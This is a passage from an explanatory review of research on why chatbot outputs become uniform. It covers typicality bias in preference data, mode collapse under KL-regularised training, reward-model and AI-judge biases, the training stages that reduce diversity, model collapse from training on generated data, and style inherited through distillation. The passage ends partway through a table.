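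Matching pairs on correctness also doesn't control for many other things raters care about, such as clarity and completeness. Length is a particular concern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer responses are preferred disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that reward models learn several correlated biases. If longer responses are also more predictable per token, part of the estimated α could be a preference for length.

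Predictable text may also be better. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used Zephyr, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, to try to make pairs of very short stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but one of the four stories they checked contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that differed in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones had breaks in logic. Across eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story six times, without knowing which story was which. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a reasonable preference for coherent stories could look like a preference for typical ones.

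Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The comparison did not control for quality, and the ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 instead of people. The results show that the pattern is widespread but add little evidence that human raters reward typicality for its own sake.

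The choice of raters may matter as well. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained creative writers compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. After the models were trained further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. The study didn't measure typicality, but a reward model trained on the lay judges' choices would have learned different preferences from one trained on the experts'.

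### Could training collapse without biased raters?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective alone is enough to cause mode collapse. Under common settings, the target distribution has a single peak, so even a model trained perfectly, with unlimited computing power and good data, would collapse.

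One reason is that the solution depends exponentially on reward. A β of 0.001 is reportedly common, and at that setting a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers leaves only the higher-scoring one, whether the gap comes from typicality, length or random error in the reward model. A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so training nearly always favours one of them.

The winner doesn't have to be typical. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a probability of about 1.7% under the reference model, while a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a probability of about 0.26%. The two become equally likely when

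β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability) = 0.25 / 1.9 ≈ 0.13

The common answer is more likely when β is above that value, and the rarer one is more likely when β is below it. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Weakening the penalty can therefore make a model's output less typical as well as less varied.

Their other reason applies when all good answers get the same reward, as in mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1. The exponential factors are then equal and cancel out, so these answers keep their original odds relative to one another at any β. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, training will preserve that imbalance but, unlike typicality bias, won't make it worse.

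In practice, the imbalance did get worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2", rewarding both equally and using no human ratings. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. Their formula predicts that the original odds should survive, so the training process itself probably caused the extra imbalance. An answer that comes up more often gets rewarded more often, which can make it even more common before training reaches the ideal solution.

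This experiment is good evidence that a model can collapse onto its earlier favourite even without biased raters. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, whose responses are longer and get varied scores. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests with a reward model. Two standard methods made its answers less varied in meaning, from 0.220 to about 0.19 on an embedding-based measure. But the number of clearly distinct answers barely changed (4.01 before, 3.96 and 3.88 after), and the word sequences became more varied. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so the collapse can be much milder than the formula implies.

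### Does the penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

GX-Chen and colleagues' title makes the penalty sound at fault. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but both papers rely on the same formula. The proof shows that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability after training, because an exponential is never zero. That rules out total collapse, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 10^43 will still never appear in practice.

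*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the other half of the objective, maximising average reward. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. The example of studio portraits and snapshots supports this view, since the portraits took over without a penalty, whereas a penalty with β = 0.02 would hold them at about 97%.

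According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), developers commonly leave out the penalty when a program can check the answers, and training then pushes the model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. But removing the penalty doesn't always reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning without it reversed a modest part of the narrowing caused by DPO.

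Researchers also disagree about whether a different penalty would help. The usual one, reverse KL, averages over the new model's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and so penalizes the new model for dropping any of them. Many researchers expect forward KL to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found that both can produce a distribution with one peak or several, and that β and the sizes of the rewards matter more. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead argues that the type of penalty is a neglected key to preserving variety in training with checkable answers.

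### Do reward models and AI judges prefer typical text?

Preference training usually relies on a reward model's scores or, increasingly, on another chatbot's judgements. These can add a typicality bias of their own.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words. All ten did so when the question was about the "best" thing, and seven did when it was about the "worst".

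Some of this effect arises because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, frequency still raised scores in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst", but only two for "best". They suspect that reward models inherit a preference for common words from the base models they are built on. This is only indirect evidence about typicality, because the One-Word Census showed that the most frequent word is often different from the most typical answer.

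Tests of chatbots as judges measure predictability more directly, using perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4, when rating summaries, favoured low-perplexity ones more strongly than human experts did. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar bias, relative to human scores, in judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These comparisons with people make it less likely that the judges favoured predictable text simply because it was better written. They also suggest that training on AI ratings would narrow the range of a model's output more than training on human ratings would.

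A preference for predictable text could also explain why chatbots favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that chatbots used as judges preferred text with low perplexity, meaning text they found more predictable, whether or not they had written it. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges assigned each token about twice the probability, on average, when the response came from their own model family rather than another. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. It is unclear whether predictability caused the favouritism, because predictability may also reflect qualities that the judges value.

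Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training gives judges this preference. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training, and had every version choose the better of two stories by the other family. The models' own stories became more predictable with training, but their judgements hardly changed, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Before post-training, OLMo-2 judges already slightly preferred predictable stories, but Zephyr judges didn't.

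Reward models can also favour a particular style, typical or not. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that scores rose or fell with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. An older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, probably because their developers had overcorrected. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an admission of uncertainty. Training strongly amplifies small gaps in reward, so any of these biases could become part of a chatbot's style.

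### How to tell the two explanations apart

Typicality bias and GX-Chen and colleagues' argument are compatible, since the bias is one source of the reward gaps that the objective magnifies. They differ in what they predict about which answers win. Taking logarithms of Zhang and colleagues' solution gives, for any two answers,

ln(new odds) = (1 + α/β) × ln(old odds) + (difference in true quality) / β

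Researchers could collect many pairs of equally good answers and plot the new log-odds against the old. Without typicality bias (α = 0), the points should follow a line with a slope of 1, with some scatter from the reward model's other errors. With the bias, the line should be steeper, and its slope should fall as the penalty β rises. For example, a slope of 5 at β = 0.02 should fall to 3 at β = 0.04.

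A steep slope alone wouldn't show that the raters' bias is the cause, because in the experiment with "1" and "2", training exaggerated the old odds even though both answers earned the same reward. A fair test would therefore need a second model, trained the same way on ratings from which the researchers had removed the typicality bias, for example by subtracting α × ln p_ref(y) from each reward. If both models concentrated equally on the base model's most probable answers, the raters' bias wouldn't be the cause. Finding equally good answers that differ in predictability would be the hard part, as Nik Khah and Bahreini discovered.

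For now, different parts of the generic style seem to need different explanations. Typicality bias fits the river of time well, because an answer that was already a favourite became even more dominant. It doesn't easily explain "tapestry" or "delve", which are rare in human writing. Sharpening should make a rare word rarer, except where it was already the most likely choice. A reward model that scored ornate writing slightly higher could make such words common, whether or not anyone found them familiar.

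## At which stage of training does the sameness appear?

Preference training makes the outputs a model already favours even more likely, so part of the explanation must lie in earlier stages. Several teams have tested open models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage to find out which ones reduce variety. They disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference training removes most of it, and about whether training creates the sameness or only reveals it.

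### Before and after post-training

The usual view is that post-training, which many researchers call "alignment", causes the sameness. An early source for this view is a 2024 paper by Kirk and others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Kirk's team found RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Parikh adds that the same training helped models generalise.

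West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked for tasks that post-training makes models worse at, and chose ones that reward unpredictability: random number generation, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek, and creative writing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit a predictable player but not one who chooses each move at random with equal probability. Base models consistently did better than post-trained models, which picked 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game situations, and produced pleasant but less original writing. Models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

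Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot shows that post-training reduces variety, but not which stage does it.

### Similar answers after the first stage

To compare the stages, Fortier and colleagues gave OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, each in two sizes, the 100 open-ended queries from the Artificial Hivemind study and collected 50 answers per query after every stage. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same query.

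| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The queries that drew the most similar answers after SFT were nearly the same as those that did at the end of training. In the paper's sample answers, all four models compare time to a river after every stage. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness is present before preference training begins.

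The scores support this better for OLMo 3 than for Tülu 3, where DPO added 0.09 to 0.10. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Tülu 3's answers after SFT were hardly more alike than those. Fortier and colleagues didn't score the base models on this test because base models need special prompts to answer at all, so the table doesn't show how much SFT contributed.

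Some of the later rise may come from phrasing. When asked for three instrumental songs for a rainy night, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B gave a bare list in its sample answer, while the finished version began "Certainly! Here are three instrumental songs". A stock opening makes two answers more similar even if they recommend different music.

### Teaching a base model to write metaphors

To find out whether SFT creates the favourites, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 pairs of requests and responses from LIMA, a small dataset with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they were watching for. The examples could teach the model the form of a metaphor, but not the comparisons being tested,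 such as time as a river.

The favourites appeared anyway. In 100 metaphors per topic, the most common comparison was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Metaphors for hope were more varied. In a repeat that adjusted all of the model's weights, 79% of the metaphors about nostalgia used a photograph and 57% of those about time used a river, but only 20% of those about doubt used a shadow. One weakness is that Claude wrote the 30 examples, so the model may have learned some of a chatbot's preferences along with the format.

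The team then added one metaphor for each of the five topics and trained again. When the new metaphors used the model's most common comparison for each topic, those comparisons rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When the metaphors used the sixth most common comparison, it reached only 1–12%. In another version, the new metaphors compared the topics to food, which the model hadn't done before. One began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of the food comparisons became common. Although training had paired the sandwich metaphor with exactly the same request, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

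A single copy of a river metaphor made rivers more common, but the sandwich metaphor needed five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their sandwich result suggests that this is too strong. Seven examples are less than 1% of the training set, and the datasets behind commercial chatbots are large enough to contain a stock phrase many times. It isn't clear whether the effect depends on the number of copies or on their share of the data. If it depends on the share, a dataset of two million pairs would need at least 10,000 copies.

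### Favourites in base models

If the favourites come from the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without further training. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the start of a sentence to complete. After "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers added a chatbot-like greeting, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the same opening, the answers became much more alike. The table shows the most common comparison after this greeting.

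| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Example metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect, but it depended on the examples. After three familiar metaphors, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. After three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, it used the river in only 27%, and 71% of its answers were spread over 26 comparisons other than the river and the thief. A base model continues a text in the style it started in, so clichéd examples lead it to produce more clichés. The friendly greeting seems to work the same way.

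The greeting may work partly because the web now contains many answers from earlier chatbots, and a base model could have learned from them how a reply that starts with "Sure!" usually continues. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other two models to converge.

Parikh looked for favourites in base models by comparing word probabilities instead of collecting answers. For each category in the One-Word Census, he took the handful of words that chatbots named most often and checked which one had the highest probability in the base model. This was the chatbots' overall favourite in 56–68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% for guessing. SFT, which was the largest step towards the common answers in the census, didn't raise this percentage but made the top answer more dominant. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the percentage stayed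 at 68%, while the favourite's average share of the probability among these words rose from 44% to 58%.

### The case against preference training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames preference training. Liu used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each model answered every question ten times. Liu then grouped the answers by wording, using the pairs of neighbouring letters in each:

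similarity = letter pairs found in both answers / letter pairs found in either

Answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 went into the same group. If all ten answers were in one group, the model had in effect given the same answer every time.

This happened on none of the 200 questions with the base model Mistral 7B, on three (1.5%) after SFT, and on eight (4.0%) after DPO had turned it into the chatbot Zephyr. Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause, but the increase after DPO was only five questions. The average number of groups per question, which is calculated from all 200, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally.

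A separate test gives Liu's conclusion better support. It measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. This spread fell to 90% of the base model's level after SFT and to 66% after DPO.

With Tülu 3, Liu found almost no effect. The finished model gave a single answer to one question in 200, and its average number of groups was slightly higher than after SFT. Fortier and colleagues found that DPO made Tülu 3's answers considerably more alike, but they used open-ended requests and compared meanings. Liu's main measure compares letter pairs, so it misses paraphrases. In a larger test with all 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu found a single group of answers for 40% of questions when comparing letter pairs and 79% when comparing embeddings. SFT could therefore have made answers alike in meaning without much effect on Liu's main measure.

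Qwen3-14B had the largest loss in Liu's study. It gave a single answer to 1.0% of the questions as a base model and 28.5% as a finished chatbot. Alibaba, its developer, hasn't published the post-SFT version, so nobody outside the company can say which stage caused the loss.

### The same model family, two different results

Diversity can be lost at different stages even within one model family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows two versions of OLMo 3 7B: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much those answers differed in meaning (1 minus their average cosine similarity).

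On average, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT and only another 4% in DPO. Instruct was 38% below the base model after SFT, and DPO removed a further 23%. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison isn't clean because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT. But Instruct regained about 40% of the variety Think had lost, which shows that training on broader data can restore some of it.

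The task matters as well. The table shows the average difference between answers for story writing and for TruthfulQA, the source of Liu's questions.

| Task and version | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Stories, Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| TruthfulQA, Think | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| TruthfulQA, Instruct | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

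For stories, most of the loss of variety comes with SFT in both versions. For TruthfulQA, Instruct loses very little in SFT and a lot in DPO, which is the pattern Liu describes. The stage that causes most of the loss therefore varies, and much of the disagreement between Liu and Fortier's team may come from their choice of questions and models.

Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO reduced variety much less. Six models trained this way kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. However, their training did not reward good stories, and an AI judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's. The same judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

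Some of the lost variety was also mistakes. On mathematics problems, 57–64% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On one coding test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the loss came from producing fewer programs that didn't work.

Making Think answer without writing out its reasoning didn't restore the variety on most tasks, which suggests that reasoning first isn't the cause. News summaries did become more varied, but their quality fell sharply.

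### Random choices that settle into one pattern

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) think that SFT and preference training play different roles. They compare post-training to a liquid crystallising around a seed and then settling. To test this, they had OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 make 15 kinds of random choice, such as rolling a die or picking a number from 1 to 50. They started each answer with one of 100 phrases, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 choices per phrase.

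In the base models, the phrase made a large difference. The most common digit was 7 with one phrase and 1 with another. After SFT, all 100 phrases produced nearly the same pattern of choices. This pattern closely resembled one that a single phrase had already produced in the base model. The researchers call that earlier pattern the seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the numbers that were most common in the seed.

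The evidence for the seed is weaker than it looks, because Samanta and colleagues found it by searching the base model's 100 patterns for the one closest to the result of SFT. With 100 candidates, a fairly close match is likely even if SFT created a new pattern. For open-ended tasks, such as naming a random colour, they couldn't find a seed. The finding that the phrase stops mattering doesn't depend on this search. After SFT, a user can no longer get a different distribution of numbers by asking in a different tone.

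### Does training create the sameness or reveal it?

To some extent, both descriptions are true. Suppose a base model treats a request for a metaphor as belonging either to a conventional text or to a more unusual one. Then

P(river) = P(conventional) × P(river if conventional) + P(unusual) × P(river if unusual)

Llama 3.1 answered with a river 82% of the time after familiar examples and 27% of the time after less conventional ones. If the model is equally likely to treat a request as either kind of text, rivers make up 54.5% of its answers. If SFT then teaches it to treat every request as conventional, that share rises to 82%, even though the model has learned nothing new about time. In that case, SFT creates the sameness that users see, but the river was already the most common answer before it.

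The dispute is factual rather than verbal when post-training changes which answer is most common. With the chatbot greeting, OLMo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, but the sample answers from its later stages all compare it to a river. Llama 3.1's most common metaphor for language changed from a bridge to a map after the fine-tuning experiment. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge such changes and suggest that a base model has several likely answers, and that the prompt or the training data determines which one it gives.

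The word "serendipity" may be a favourite that SFT introduced. When asked to pick a word, OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never chose it in 199 answers. After SFT, it was the most common choice, at 14%. Parikh searched the 2.15 million SFT examples and found the word in only 395 of them. But some examples show a model using an imaginary tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those examples caused the change. The word's share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

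### Why would models from different companies agree?

Most of these experiments measure how much one model repeats itself, so they don't explain why models from different companies produce similar outputs. The similarity could come from shared web text, similar fine-tuning data, or similar ideas of what makes a good answer.

Shared web text is the best-supported explanation. Base models from three developers all tended to represent doubt with a shadow and language with a bridge when their text began with the same greeting, although their images for time and nostalgia differed. The base models in Parikh's test also tended to rank the chatbots' most common choices first. Samanta and colleagues report that a seed from one family's base model can predict the result of supervised fine-tuning in another family. But they chose that seed by comparing it with the other family's results, so the test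 shows only that the two base models contain similar patterns. None of these studies trained base models on different collections of text, which would test the explanation directly.

OLMo 3 could also have learned favourites from other companies' models, because some of its supervised fine-tuning examples came from models made by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The experiment with rivers and sandwiches, the closest thing to a test of this, suggests that shared examples would mostly strengthen favourites that the base models already have in common, unless an unusual answer came up repeatedly. Parikh proposes testing this more directly by training the same base model with and without the examples that contain "serendipity".

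If raters and AI judges everywhere like the same kind of answer, preference training should make different companies' models more alike. Of these studies, only Parikh's compares each stage with other companies' chatbots, and it shows little sign of this. DPO moved the two OLMo models slightly closer to the common answers (from 2.44 to 2.18 bits of surprisal for the larger one) and Tülu 3 slightly further away (from 5.62 to 5.75). But one-word answers give raters very little to judge, and shared taste could have more influence on tone, layout and length. To measure that, researchers would have to train different base models on the same set of preferences and see whether their longer answers become more alike.

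## Does training on AI output make the style narrower?

OLMo 3's developers fine-tuned it partly on examples from other companies' models, and future models will learn from a web that contains more and more generated text. Either kind of reuse could pass the generic style on to new models and narrow it each time. A widely reported experiment that seems to show this narrowing involved no training.

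### A loop of pictures and captions

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published the experiment in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion XL a prompt of at most 30 words, had a second model, LLaVA, describe the picture, and used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this for 100 rounds with each of 100 varied prompts at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

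The pictures drifted away from their prompts, whatever the subject, according to the press release in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures*. One prompt described a prime minister trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit over newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the 100th a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. The researchers found that the runs kept ending in 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and urban night scenes, and called the results "visual elevator music".

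The pictures also converged when the team used longer prompts or more randomness, and when it repeated the task with four image generators and four captioning models. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that most of the runs that lasted 1,000 rounds had settled on a motif by about round 100, though a few switched to a different one several hundred rounds later.

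Elgammal (2026) points out in *'Visual elevator music'* that nobody retrained either model during the experiment. Both models were the same in round 100 as in round 1. The experiment shows where outputs drift under repeated description and generation, but not what future training on AI output will do.

The drift occurs because the generator uses its defaults for whatever the caption leaves out, as in Thomson's test, and the next caption describes those defaults as if someone had asked for them. Elgammal notes that people lose detail in captions too. Hintze mainly blames the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph.

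Small biases also add up over 100 rounds. Suppose a picture of a lighthouse has a 1% chance per round of turning into a picture of a meeting, and a meeting has a 10% chance of turning into a lighthouse. In the long run, about 91% of the pictures would show lighthouses, even though a single request for a meeting would produce one 90% of the time. The narrowing to 12 motifs is therefore more extreme than what a user sees after one request.

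Some subjects last through such loops better than others. In an earlier experiment, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that fewer than 40% of the pictures that started with a toilet still contained one from round 10 onwards. Fire hydrants also tended to disappear, but people, elephants, trains and apples didn't.

### How rare items disappear

Model collapse involves retraining on AI output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of its data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

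The simplest cause is chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. A die reweighted to match those ten rolls can never show a 2.

The same thing can happen to a rare metaphor. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 texts, reproduces their proportions perfectly, and writes 1,000 new texts. The next model trains only on those new texts. The table shows the probability that a metaphor has vanished.

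| Texts with the metaphor at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

This process removes text at random, regardless of how typical it is, but rare items are more likely to disappear because they have fewer copies. Shumailov and colleagues show that if it continues for long enough, only one item will be left, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A metaphor in 85% of the texts would have an 85% chance.

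Sampling at a low temperature favors the more likely answer. For a choice between two one-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. If each new model learns from answers sampled that way, a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31 after one generation, and the odds reach about 430,000 to 1 after five, even with unlimited data.

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse on real text by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, which became the training data for the next generation. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also strange text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

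The models got only slightly worse when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. Those runs also trained for twice as long, so the original data may not fully explain this. The program searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, which favoured typical text from the start.

### What happens when the original data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that people don't delete the existing data on the internet after training a model. They compared two procedures, one in which each model's output replaced the previous training data and one in which it was added to all the earlier data, including the original data.

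Replacing the training data of small language models with AI output made each generation worse at predicting the original kind of text. Adding AI output to the existing data did not, and sometimes the models improved. However, the "real" data in this test were short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the variety of human writing would survive.

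A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations have ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

This sum is 1.55 after ten generations and never reaches 1.65. More data alone isn't enough. When the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the contributions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

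The results were worse for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a simple type of image generator on photographs of faces. Its error rose over the generations even when new output was added to the earlier data, though much more slowly than when the output replaced that data. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

A rare feature can become rarer in training data even if nobody deletes it. If one text in a set of 1,000 human texts compares time to a candle, adding 10,000 generated texts that never do so cuts the comparison's share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11,000, yet a measure of average error would hardly change.

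### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers defining "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same chart, disagreed because it had stopped rising.

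Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues think catastrophic failure is unlikely as long as real data remain and developers keep improving their filters. But they expect some rare kinds of data to be lost, and say it is unclear how many or how quickly. This expected loss matters more for the generic style than the risk of catastrophic failure. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so it isn't an independent assessment of them.

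They also calculate how many generations chance alone would take to leave only a single item. That number is proportional to the amount of data, so with the whole web as training data it could take trillions of generations. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for broad narrowing within a few generations. A consistent preference for typical output could narrow the style much faster, as the temperature example shows.

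Mathematical results from 2025 and 2026 still seem to conflict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an earlier proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

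These results are partly about different questions, because a model's errors can stay within a limit while the model is still worse than one trained only on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the stricter standard, counting a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data.

How much the style narrows also depends on which outputs developers keep for training. *No Model Required* (2026) tested filters for models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output. Selecting texts by how repetitive they were preserved a larger vocabulary and reduced repetition, while selecting them by the model's own probabilities made no significant difference to variety.

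The web already contains enough AI text for this to be a practical question. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a detector on English-language pages sampled from the Internet Archive. They estimate that about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with none before ChatGPT.

The AI pages were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both figures are very low because most web pages are unrelated. The AI pages may also be more alike because people use AI for certain kinds of page, such as marketing.

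Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and how similar the pages were in style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. The study had only 33 monthly samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Developers can keep AI output out of their training data, as Krea did with AI-made images in pretraining. Dolezal and colleagues expect the effect on post-training to be small, because most post-training data don't come from the web. But developers often fill those datasets with model output on purpose.

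### Learning style from another model

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", usually a larger one. They want the student to learn a skill, but it can pick up the teacher's habits as well.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, on the output of five newer models, then tried to identify each copy's "teacher" from its writing. Overall similarity between the texts was almost useless, but grammatical patterns worked better. A classifier trained to recognise each teacher's typical sequences of four word types, such as article, adjective, noun and preposition ("a quiet town in"), identified the right teacher roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

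The student models had therefore copied some of their teachers' sentence structure. The method would probably work less well on commercial chatbots, which may learn from several teacher models and go through further training.

How a student model learns also affects how much of its teacher's style it copies. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) taught small models to solve reasoning problems. The students copied less of their teachers' incidental style when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each token. This happened when training used reverse KL, which penalises a student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

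Stories may be an example of inheritance in current models. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts like "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara.

The researchers looked for the source in OLMo 3's public training data. The table shows how often two of the names appeared per million words.

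| Collection | "Elias" | "Elara" |
|---|---|---|
| Novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
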